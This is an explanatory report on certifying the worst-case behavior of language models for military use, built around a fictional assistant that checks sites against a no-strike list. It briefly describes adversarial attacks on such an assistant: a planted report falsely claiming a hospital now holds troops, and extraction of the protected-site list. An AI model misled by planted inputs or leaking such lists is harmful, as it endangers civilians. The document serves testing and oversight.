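# Certifying the Worst-Case Behavior of Language Models for Military Use

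## What has to be certified, and who approves it

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, and people use it by typing questions or instructions. Armed forces have started to use such models in staff work. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, names faster military planning as a common application and describes systems that propose courses of action or recommend strike packages. To certify such a tool before a commander relies on it, evaluators have to find out how often it goes wrong and in what conditions, and an official has to accept the remaining risk.

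The evidence is hard to get because a model can answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, and an enemy has good reason to look for the wording that fails. Callahan, who works at the AI vendor Scale AI, describes a benchmark that the company built with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Prominent models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or the United Kingdom than when advising China, Russia or India, so the advice depended on which country the scenario named. Callahan concludes that testers should ask whether a specific system does its task lawfully in a specific context, rather than whether an AI is trustworthy in general. A vendor has an interest in that conclusion, but it also follows from how a failure rate is calculated, which requires a specified task and set of inputs.

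### Query risk, failure rate and worst case

A model writes its answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software around it usually picks one by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. *Query risk* is the probability that one fixed input produces a critical failure when the software samples the output this way. A *critical failure* is an output that the requirement defines as unacceptable because of its possible consequence. The input is everything the model receives: the user's question, the developer's standing instructions, earlier messages in the conversation and any documents the software has fetched.

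Developers can turn off random sampling so that the model always picks the most likely token. Query risk is then 0 or 1 for each input, except that small numerical differences between runs occasionally change which token is picked. This makes tests easier to repeat, but an input that fails once will fail nearly every time.

One fictional example is an assistant that helps military planners check locations against a no-strike list, which records places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and places of worship. A planner types in a location by name, map reference or loose description, and the assistant searches the current list and replies that the location is on it or is unrestricted. An ordinary database search would handle exact names, but the assistant uses a language model because planners write in shorthand and places have several names.

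The critical failure is calling a listed site unrestricted. The opposite error, calling an unlisted warehouse protected, wastes time and perhaps a military opportunity, but it is not critical under the requirement. A reply such as "no confident match, check the list by hand" is safe, though an assistant that always gave it would be useless. Only queries about listed sites can produce the critical failure, and the assistant receives 24,000 of them a year.

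Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that all 24,000 concern one hospital and take one of three forms.

| Query | Share of queries | Queries a year | Query risk | Expected critical failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Tarvin District Hospital on the no-strike list?" | 90% | 21,600 | 0.0001 | 2.2 |
| "NSL check, Tarvin dist hosp" | 9.9% | 2,376 | 0.001 | 2.4 |
| "Is the old barracks on Mill Road on the no-strike list?" (the hospital now occupies the barracks) | 0.1% | 24 | 0.5 | 12.0 |

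The *failure rate* is query risk averaged over the inputs expected in a stated use. If p(x) is the share of queries that take the form x, and q(x) is the query risk of that form, then:

failure rate = Σ p(x) q(x) = (0.9 × 0.0001) + (0.099 × 0.001) + (0.001 × 0.5) = 0.000689

That is about 1 in 1,450, or 16.5 critical failures a year. The *worst case* is the highest query risk over a stated set of inputs, max q(x). For these three queries it is 0.5, more than 700 times the 1-in-1,450 figure for the same model.

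The average failure rate can also change when the model doesn't. If a unit starts working from old maps, and the barracks wording rises from 0.1% to 10% of queries at the expense of the first wording, the average rises to about 5%, or about 1,200 critical failures a year, while the worst-case failure probability stays at 0.5. An evaluator who draws 1,000 test queries from the original traffic has about a 61% chance of seeing no failure from the barracks wording. A *tail failure* is a critical failure so rare that ordinary test sets usually miss it.

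The worst case also has a weakness, which is that it depends on the set of inputs. Over all possible strings of text, the worst case for a present-day model is probably close to 1, because for almost any output, some string will get the model to write it. The figure becomes informative once someone has written down the set, such as every name on the list, in each of its recorded spellings, inserted into 200 agreed forms of question.

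### How the input can vary

*Input variation* is any difference in the model's input that should not change the correct behavior, or that the model must handle safely. The mildest kind is the *paraphrase*, a rewording that keeps the meaning and therefore the correct answer. For example, "Does the no-strike list include Tarvin District Hospital?" is a paraphrase of the first query in the table. "Is Tarvin District Hospital clear of the no-strike list?" changes the correct answer from yes to no, so a test that treats it as a paraphrase will score correct answers as failures.

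A *context shift* is a difference between test conditions and field conditions. For example, testers may have built their questions from exercises in one country, with English place names. The unit then deploys to a region where its staff spell the same village four ways and paste whole radio logs into the question box. Nobody has attacked the system, but the test questions no longer represent the ones it gets.

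An *adversarial input* is one that someone has searched for or designed in order to cause a failure. An enemy who knows that the assistant reads local reports could plant one saying that the Tarvin hospital closed last month and that troops have moved into the building. Friendly testers also produce adversarial inputs when they look for failures before the assistant is fielded. These inputs have no natural frequency, because an enemy who finds one that works can send it repeatedly. Average performance on ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to performance against a deliberate opponent, and the worst case is more relevant.

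The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security, similarly distinguishes reliability from robustness. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance across varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. Neither definition includes a number, but the failure rate roughly measures reliability, and tests under input variation roughly measure robustness.

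Evaluators have three ways of getting assurance:

- Sampling: they run the system on many inputs drawn from the stated use, count the critical failures and compute a *confidence bound*, a limit on the failure rate from a method that is wrong no more often than a stated share of the time, such as 5%.
- Proof: they show mathematically that no input in a defined set can produce the critical failure.
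- *Operational test*: testers independent of the developer observe representative users working with the complete system under realistic conditions.

An *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions, can draw on all of them.

### The US route to operational use

In the United States, several officials share responsibility for certifying a language model, each for one part of the judgment. Most of them would review the no-strike assistant.

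| Step | Who is responsible | Would the no-strike assistant meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental test | Developer and program manager | Yes |
| Operational test | The military service's independent test agency | Yes, if the service buys it through an acquisition program |
| Oversight of testing | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Only if the Director selects it |
| Cybersecurity authorization | Authorizing official | Yes |
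| Interoperability certification | Joint Interoperability Test Command, for data exchanged between services or agencies | Probably, since the list comes from elsewhere |
| Decision to field | Acquisition decision-maker | Yes, in an acquisition program |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Three senior Pentagon officials | No, while it only advises |

In a developmental test, the developer and the program manager (the official who runs the purchase) check whether the product meets its specification. For the assistant, engineers would ask the model stored questions about known list entries and fix any errors they find. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering can select a program for closer oversight and give the decision-maker a separate analysis of the test data.

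The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets the rules for the next stage for systems that the department acquires through its regular process. The independent agency must evaluate the version intended for the field, with trained operators and the threats they can expect there, including cyberattack. The contractor's staff may take part only in the roles they would have in real operations. This rule is especially important for a language model, because a company engineer who sat beside the planner and reworded each question that went wrong would hide the failures that the agency needs to see.

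For software programs, an initial operational test must support the decision to field the system. A smaller operational assessment can support an early, limited release in one theater, but it cannot replace the initial test. Later changes to the system, its mission or the threat can require follow-on testing, and the department expects this testing to be "more dynamic" for AI-enabled systems. DoD Manual 5000.101 contains the detailed rules for testing AI-enabled systems.

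The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Secretary of Defense's principal adviser on operational testing. The Director chooses which systems go on an oversight list, monitors their tests and reports on them independently. A modest text tool might never be put on that list, in which case the service's own test agency would provide the independent assessment. The acquisition decision-maker, called the milestone decision authority, and not the Director, decides whether to field a system, weighing the test reports along with cost, schedule and military need. A sound approval states an *operating envelope*: the tasks, users, data and conditions it covers.

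Cybersecurity authorization is a separate, parallel process. An authorizing official decides whether the risk of running the software on a military network is acceptable, and grants or refuses an authorization to operate. The official considers factors such as access, stored data and known software flaws. An assistant with a valid authorization could still wrongly identify a hospital as an unrestricted target.

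A command could also avoid much of this by giving a general-purpose chatbot already on its network a copy of the no-strike list and a page of instructions. It would have much the same tool within hours. The 2024 instruction covers systems that the department acquires, so this step would probably not trigger a new operational test.

### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue update

Autonomous weapons need extra approval under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Developers of both must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against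 adversaries who adapt.

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapons project before formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second review takes place before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. At this stage the reviewers check, among other things, that testers have assessed reliability under realistic conditions, that someone will monitor changes in environment, data inputs and use, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures can require a new review, which could happen often if the system uses a language model that its vendor replaces every few months.

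One purpose of the directive is to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, which its glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable. The under secretary for research is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attack. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The earlier version of the policy allowed such waivers too (Breaking Defense, 2023). A recent change in the law requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

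On June 5, 2026, in NSPM-11, the president ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by about September 3, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this the policy's first fixed revision cycle. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would limit the risks of a revision that compressed testing. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Gallego warned of friendly fire and civilian harm if the update weakened safeguards.

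The 2023 text is the latest public version of the directive, and by early December 2026 there appeared to be no public report of a new one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was still arguing in late July for an update to the definitions. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, wrote on December 2 about the Pentagon's plans for a new drone command and did not mention a reissued directive. This is weak evidence that the directive is unchanged, because the department must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days but need not make that notice public.

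Under that text, the no-strike assistant falls outside the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapon systems. If the department built it into software that cues or ranks targets for an operator as part of a weapon system, the directive's testing rules would apply, but the senior review would not, because the operator would still choose the target. If the word "unrestricted" cleared a weapon to select and engage the target by itself, the senior review would normally apply too. The advisory version is the realistic one for now. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reported that the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model within autonomous weapon systems.

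CSIS proposes treating a software kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. A no-strike check is one of those steps, so an assistant that now counts as office software could come under the directive. If a planner acts on a wrong answer from the assistant, the danger to the hospital is the same however the software is classified.

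## Setting the requirement: how the military bounds rare failures

Before anyone tests the no-strike assistant, someone has to decide how many critical failures it may produce. The armed forces have set such limits for weapons for decades, and how they check that a weapon meets its limit depends on how rare the failure has to be. If a missile may fail one time in ten, testers fire missiles and count the failures. When the limit is one accidental nuclear detonation in a billion weapon lifetimes, failures are too rare to count in tests, so the evidence has to come mostly from the weapon's design.

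### Why Congress wanted independent tests

In 1971 Congress told the Department of Defense to report the results of its operational tests. The Deputy Secretary then had each service choose a field command, independent of the developers and the eventual users, to run the tests, as the National Academies recount. A conflict of interest remained inside the Pentagon, because the director of testing reported to the under secretary who was also responsible for developing the weapons. In *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Asman (1983) complained that the services often tried new weapons against easy targets and lowered the standard when results were poor.

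In *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983), Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), testified that testers lacked aerial targets and simulators of enemy electronic warfare. The Defense Department was therefore fielding major weapons "with little or no knowledge of their actual performance capabilities".

That year Congress created DOT&E to oversee the tests independently. The Senate voted 91 to 5 after trouble with the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). David Pryor, a senator who helped write the law, was still defending it 12 years later in *Operational Test and Evaluation* (Pryor, 1995), where he compared the old arrangement to "students grading their own exams".

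Independent testing was meant to keep developers from judging their own work, and realistic testing was meant to keep weapons from passing in conditions that no soldier would meet. The U.S. Code defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users".

The makers of the Javelin anti-tank missile changed its design in more than 50 ways after its first operational test in 1993. The Army considered technical tests sufficient and planned no further operational test until after full production had begun. According to GAO's *Impact of DOD's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (1997), DOT&E insisted on one before then and made soldiers carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing. Some missiles then failed to leave the tube because of a badly designed wiring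 harness, which the Army later replaced. Vendors repeat the Army's argument for skipping the test when they update a language model and report that its benchmark scores have held up.

GAO examined 13 weapons programs and concluded that DOT&E had made tests more thorough and realistic. But DOT&E could not guarantee that only proven weapons went into production, or that fielded weapons would work. Service officials often thought the extra tests were unnecessary, or unrealistic given their budgets. This dispute is partly about which of two errors a test should avoid.

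### Consumer's risk and producer's risk

Testers usually have few missiles to fire, so a bad missile can pass or a good one can fail by chance. Statisticians call the probability of accepting a bad product the *consumer's risk*, and the probability of rejecting a good one the *producer's risk*.

Suppose the Army wants a missile that works at least 90% of the time. Under a classic plan, testers fire 22 and accept the design only if all of them work. A design that works exactly 90% of the time passes with probability 0.9^22, or 9.8%, and a worse one passes less often. The consumer's risk, which is the chance that a substandard design passes, is therefore under 10%, and testers say that 22 successes show 90% reliability at 90% confidence. The 90% confidence means that the test rejects a substandard design at least 90% of the time, not that this design has a 90% chance of being good.

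Now suppose the missile works 98% of the time, so its failure rate is a fifth of what the Army permits. The probability that it gets through 22 shots without a failure is 0.98^22, or 64%, so the Army would reject it in 36% of such tests.

Testers can reduce the producer's risk without raising the consumer's risk if they fire more missiles and tolerate some failures.

| Missiles fired | Failures allowed | Chance that a 90% missile passes | Chance that a 98% missile fails |
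|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 9.8% | 36% |
| 38 | 1 | 9.5% | 18% |
| 52 | 2 | 9.7% | 9% |

The third plan keeps both risks under 10%, but it uses up 30 more missiles than the first. A program that can't afford them has to build a better product instead. To have a 90% chance of passing a 90%-confidence test that allows no failures, a product must fail only about one-twentieth as often as the requirement permits. The same is true of software, so an assistant that barely meets its limit will probably fail any test strict enough to prove that it does.

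### Fuzes and nuclear weapons

A fuze sets off a shell, bomb or warhead, and one that works too early can kill the people handling the weapon. Under MIL-STD-1316, the US standard for fuze safety, at most one in a million safety systems may fail before someone deliberately starts the arming sequence. To demonstrate that rate at 90% confidence, using the method they use for a missile's reliability, testers would need to test 2.3 million fuzes without a failure.

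The standard instead requires at least two independent safety features, each released by a different physical effect and each able to prevent accidental arming by itself. In an artillery shell, one lock typically opens under the violent acceleration in the barrel and the other under the shell's spin. Dropping a crate may jolt the shell inside, but it won't make the shell spin thousands of times a minute.

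If each lock fails once in 1,000 times, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Testers can check each lock directly, and 2,995 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000 times. If both locks pass, testers can be at least 90% confident that both meet that limit. About 6,000 trials can therefore replace 2.3 million, provided that nothing in the fuze's life defeats both locks at once. Engineers support that assumption by analyzing how each part can fail and by dropping, shaking and heating the fuze.

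The limits for nuclear weapons are stricter still. Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission, set them in 1968. In normal conditions, the probability that faulty components cause a premature nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In a fire, plane crash or other accident, the limit is one in a million per accident. If the conventional explosive starts detonating at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT may not exceed one in a million.

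Testing can't measure a failure rate this low, so designers make the weapon fail in predictable ways. In modern US weapons, switches called strong links block the electrical energy that could start a detonation, and they close only on a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Other parts, called weak links, are essential for detonation and stop working at lower temperatures than the strong links. A fire should therefore disable the weapon before the switches fail. Testers can burn and crush these parts separately. The one-in-a-billion figure comes from an analysis that combines the results, and it could be wrong if the analysts missed a possible accident.

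A 1961 accident shows how such an analysis can go wrong. A B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, putting one of its hydrogen bombs through several steps of the normal arming sequence. Parker Jones, a weapons-safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded in 1969 that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. Safety devices that looked separate on paper shared a weakness, because a crash could imitate several of the conditions that were supposed to indicate a deliberate release.

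An engineer could apply the same idea to the no-strike assistant by running an ordinary database search alongside the model. The software would reply "unrestricted" only if neither found a match. This works well when a query uses the hospital's exact name, which the model misses once in 10,000 times and the search should always find. It doesn't help when the query is "the old barracks on Mill Road" and the list doesn't record that the hospital now occupies the barracks. The search then misses the hospital every time and the model misses it half the time, so together they fail as often as the model alone.

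### MIL-STD-882E and the problem of software

For hazards in general, military programs use MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's 2012 standard for system safety. Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability. The severity levels are catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible, and a hazard that could kill someone is catastrophic. The probability levels run from frequent to improbable, with a further level for hazards that the designers have eliminated. The suggested probabilities are at least 1 in 10 for frequent, 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 for probable, and less than 1 in a million for improbable.

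A matrix combines the severity and probability ratings into a high, serious, medium or low risk. A hazard that could kill someone is a serious risk even at the "remote" level, which covers probabilities from one in a million to one in 1,000. Under the department's acquisition rules, a program manager can accept a medium risk, but only the service's top acquisition official can accept a high one. A representative of the users must also agree to accept any high or serious risk.

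Software is an exception because, according to the standard, the failure probability of a single software function is very hard to determine and cannot be obtained from past data. Engineers can learn how quickly a valve wears out by studying thousands of similar valves, but a programming error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. Engineers therefore grade software by how severe the mishap could be and how much control the software has, and the grade determines how rigorously they must develop and test it. The table gives the result for software that could contribute to a death.

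| Degree of control | What the software does | Work the standard calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no time for anyone to intervene | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act | The same |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands, but several independent safeguards stand in the way of a mishap | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety tests |
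| Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information for a decision | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
| No safety impact | Has no part in the hazard | None specific to safety |

The no-strike assistant would probably count as influential as long as it only advises planners. If its reply cleared a weapon to fire without human review, it would move to the top row.

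Rigorous development is a reasonable substitute for a failure probability when people write the code, because a reviewer can read it and trace each safety requirement to particular lines. It is a poor substitute for a language model, whose behavior comes from billions of numbers acquired in training. A reviewer can learn almost nothing by reading them. But evaluators can put a very large number of queries to a model and count its failures, and because each reply involves a random draw, query risk has a definite meaning. The arguments against using a failure probability and for relying on code review are therefore both weaker for a language model than for ordinary software.

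### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is an air-defense system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can engage them with little human help. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23 a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the plane as a missile homing in on radar, the plane's identification signal had apparently failed, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide. On April 2 Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system identified the plane as an incoming ballistic missile.

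Patriot had been through many years of development, testing and upgrades. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's electronic identification of friendly aircraft had already performed badly in training exercises. The board could not explain why nobody had fixed the problem. The system was largely automatic, which suited the heavy missile attacks its designers expected, and operators had learned to trust the software.

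The war was very different from such an attack. The batteries faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between a Patriot battery and a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. If there were two million encounters, for example, two shoot-downs would be a rate of one per million. A test with a few dozen friendly aircraft would almost certainly miss an error that rare.

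Testers should therefore work out the permitted failure rate from the number of times the system will face the situation in the field, rather than from the number of targets they can afford for a test. The shoot-downs also show the limits of a human check. The soldiers could have overruled the software, but they were not an independent lock in the fuze standard's sense, because they got most of their information from the same system and had little time to look elsewhere.

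### What DoD Manual 5000.101 requires

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains DOT&E's detailed rules for AI. The rules extend the ideas of 1983 to systems that learn from data, and would cover much of what the no-strike assistant does.

Testers must now also have an independent test set that shares no example with the developers' data, and they may not show it to the developers. The test set has to represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include examples unlike the training data. For the no-strike assistant, this would mean queries from real planners, with their abbreviations and spelling mistakes. Developers train large language models on much of the public internet, so testers could be confident that the test set was separate only if they had written the queries themselves or taken them from closed networks.

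Testers must also define in advance what makes a test adequate. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how well the combinations of conditions in the test data match those in the field. It lists combinatorial testing as one possible method. Even 10,000 well-spelled questions about hospitals would not adequately test a model for planners who paste in map references and use local nicknames.

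Adversarial tests must cover "data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Poisoning means corrupting the data that developers use to train or test a model. Evasion means giving a finished system an adversarial input, such as the planted report about the Tarvin hospital. Interrogation and extraction are ways to get information out of a system. For example, an enemy who could get the assistant to list every protected site would know where to hide weapons.

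The rules also apply after fielding. The test plan must describe how the program will detect changes in the design or the environment that call for more tests. Testers must support monitoring for shifts in the incoming data, as well as ways to switch the system off or return to an earlier version. If a unit started working from old maps, this monitoring might reveal the jump in queries about the old barracks before anyone acted on a wrong answer.

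The manual sets no numerical limit on failures. It calls for measures such as accuracy and recall (the share of real cases that a system identifies), but leaves the required values to each program. Even an assistant with 99.9% recall on listed sites could wrongly call a site unrestricted 24 times in a year of 24,000 queries about listed sites.

A more basic problem is that the manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI", which excludes language models. Its writers focused mainly on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labeled examples, because they considered it the most mature area for these tests. They promised an update when procedures for the other types had matured. They still tell testers to plan for hallucinations, though these are a typical fault of generative models.

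If a service bought the no-strike assistant, the assistant would still need an operational test under the 2024 instruction, but the testers would have no detailed procedures for this kind of model.

The department does not seem to have filled this gap. In July 2026, its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications* (DoW is the Department of War, the department's newer name), still showed the December 2024 text with no change entered. No revised version appears to have come out by early December. In March, DOT&E promised in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to "reexamine and overhaul T&E [test and evaluation] policy, guidance, and manuals", but the report's introduction gives no date and does not mention the exclusion.

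Meanwhile, the department has given its staff access to generative AI. GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial models, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

DOT&E, the office that would have to write the missing procedures, is also much smaller than it was. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff and drop any function that the law did not require. Its authorized civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month and had recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" (Scanlon 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*).

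By the end of July 2026, the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren. The Pentagon says the staff cuts will save money (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The cuts could also leave fewer independent experts to question a vendor's test results for a language model.

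### A number for the no-strike assistant

Suppose the command that wants the assistant will accept at most a 1% chance of any critical failure in a year. If p is the failure rate, the chance of getting through the year's 24,000 queries about listed sites without a critical failure is (1 − p)^24,000, and the limit follows:

1 − (1 − p)^24,000 ≤ 0.01

p ≤ 1 − 0.99^(1/24,000) ≈ 0.00000042

This is about 4.2 in 10 million, or one critical failure in 2.4 million queries. At 24,000 queries a year, the command would expect about one such failure per century.

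The formula assumes that queries are independent draws from the same traffic. Real queries are not, because planners repeat themselves and a single operation can produce hundreds of queries about the same town. This makes little difference to the limit, since the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the expected number of failures, which is 24,000 × p. To keep that number at or below 0.01, the command needs p to be at most 4.17 in 10 million, however the failures cluster.

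The assistant described earlier had a failure rate of 0.000689, more than 1,600 times the limit. Even if engineers completely fixed the barracks wording, the rate would still be about 450 times the limit. To prove compliance with the new limit by counting alone, evaluators would need to run millions of test queries without a critical failure.

The limit also depends on how many commands and years the 1% covers. If 20 commands adopted the assistant and each allowed itself a 1% risk per year, the chance of at least one critical failure among them in a year would be 18%. To keep the total at 1%, the failure rate would have to be 20 times lower, at about 2.1 in 100 million. Similarly, a 1% chance each year adds up to 9.6% over ten years of service.

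An official who used the suggested figures in MIL-STD-882E could therefore rate the same hazard in two ways. For a single query, a probability of 4.2 in 10 million is "improbable", which makes a possible death a medium risk. Over ten years, the probability is 9.6%, which is "probable" and makes the risk high. The second rating is better for an approval decision because the official is accepting years of use rather than one query.

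An assistant can meet a limit on its average failure rate even if it fails every time on a wording that makes up one in 10 million queries. A limit on the worst case would prevent this, but for ordinary use the command accepts a limit on the average over a stated mix of queries. It deals with changes in that mix and with hostile inputs separately.

The requirement is that, on the queries the command's planners normally send, the assistant may call a listed site unrestricted in no more than 4.2 of every 10 million queries about listed sites. The evaluators must show this at 95% confidence. The assistant must also give a definite and correct answer to at least 80% of all queries, including those about unlisted places, so an assistant that always tells planners to check the list by hand would fail.

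### Who may set the tolerance

The 1% is a choice about how much risk of hitting a hospital is acceptable, and it can't be derived from statistics. Under the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), the program manager and the testers agree on a plan that lists what a system must achieve before each acquisition decision. The plan has to include the number, but neither party is well placed to choose it. The program manager has to keep to a budget and schedule, and testers who set the number would be judging their own standard as well as the product.

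Other officials have parts of the necessary authority. Military users state what they need through a formal requirements process, which the department replaced in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on requirements for AI systems and oversees their responsible use across the department. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that this office had workforce and collaboration problems. Under the directive on autonomous weapons, the under secretary for research oversees minimum thresholds of risk, but that directive does not cover an advisory tool.

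The most defensible arrangement is probably that the command proposes the tolerance, with advice from its lawyers, and an official senior enough to accept a high risk approves it in writing. Both steps should happen before the tests. An official who already knows that the assistant fails once in 100,000 queries will be tempted to call that rate acceptable. The services used to lower standards in this way for weapons that tested badly.

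A command that fields the assistant without setting a maximum failure rate still accepts some rate of failure, but doesn't know what it is. Some people will object to setting any maximum, because it seems to permit a certain amount of harm to hospitals. The law of war contains no permitted error rate and requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets, so even a low failure rate doesn't allow anyone to skip a feasible check.

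A harder objection is that human planners don't have to meet any such number, although they make the same kind of mistake. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without receiving the list.

Suppose that planners who check the list by hand wrongly clear a listed site once in 1,000 times, and the assistant does so once in 10,000. Over 24,000 queries, the assistant would reduce the expected errors from 24 to 2.4. But its error rate would still be about 240 times the required maximum, so the command would keep checking by hand, which is more dangerous.

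Two considerations justify a stricter limit for the assistant than the human error rate, but not necessarily one that is thousands of times stricter. Planners tend to make different mistakes, whereas every copy of a model shares the same weakness, so one bad wording can cause errors across a whole theater, and an enemy can exploit that weakness. A quick tool may also lead planners to check more targets in less time, and if the number of strikes rises, total errors may not fall even if the error rate per query does.

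The command could settle much of this by testing its own planners. It could give them a sample of the same queries under realistic time pressure, with the list but without the assistant, and count how often they clear a protected site. If they did so once in 1,000 queries, the command would have good reason to reconsider its limit of 4.2 in 10 million. If a second planner or a lawyer normally caught those errors, the fair comparison would be with the whole team's error rate.

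## Building a test set of reworded inputs

The no-strike assistant's requirement covers the queries that the command's planners normally send, so evaluators need test queries that resemble those. In the fictional Tarvin example, one wording was far riskier than the others. Researchers have measured how much real models' answers change with the wording, and the results vary with the model, the task and the scoring method.

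### How much wording changes the answer

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) asked five models to advise the US president in a fictional crisis over Taiwan. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats crowd a damaged American destroyer and fire on a helicopter. The models wrote a paragraph of recommendations in their own words, whereas models in earlier wargame studies had picked actions from a fixed list.

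The researchers compared free text using BERTScore, a program that turns each word into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning in context and matches it to the closest word in the other text. Inconsistency is one minus the similarity score, so identical texts score 0 and unrelated texts score about 1. Swapping synonyms in a text gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, reordering its sentences gave 0.17, and changing its meaning while keeping its structure gave 0.37. The researchers therefore treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two recommendations differed in substance.

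They first gave each model the same prompt 20 times and averaged the score over all 190 pairs of answers. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, was at its default of 1.0. All five models gave answers that differed in substance.

They then tested four OpenAI models at temperature 0, which removes the random draw, and varied the prompt instead. For Level One, they wrote two alternatives to each line of the briefing and assembled 20 versions with the same meaning. For Level Two, they changed the crisis, the country the model advised, and the model's role (adviser or automatic decision-maker).

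Level One rewording caused less inconsistency than repeating one prompt at a temperature of 1.0. Its effect was about the same as sampling at 0.2, and smaller for GPT-4. Level Two changes caused about as much inconsistency as sampling at 0.6 to 0.8 for most models. The researchers state in their abstract that equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than sampling does, but their results support this mainly for Level Two, where the prompts are not all equivalent because some briefings are about Taiwan and others are about Greece and Turkey.

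The score also measures disagreement, not error. Two different recommendations can both be sound, and an assistant that wrongly called the hospital unrestricted in every wording would still be scored as perfectly consistent.

Later researchers used questions with known answers. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used a model to reword each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions in five ways, then tested 34 models on the reworded questions. Scores fell significantly, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. A buyer could therefore still use the original questions to choose between models, but not to estimate how often the chosen one would be wrong. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two small models lost 6 to 10 points on reworded science questions, perhaps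 partly because they had memorized the originals.

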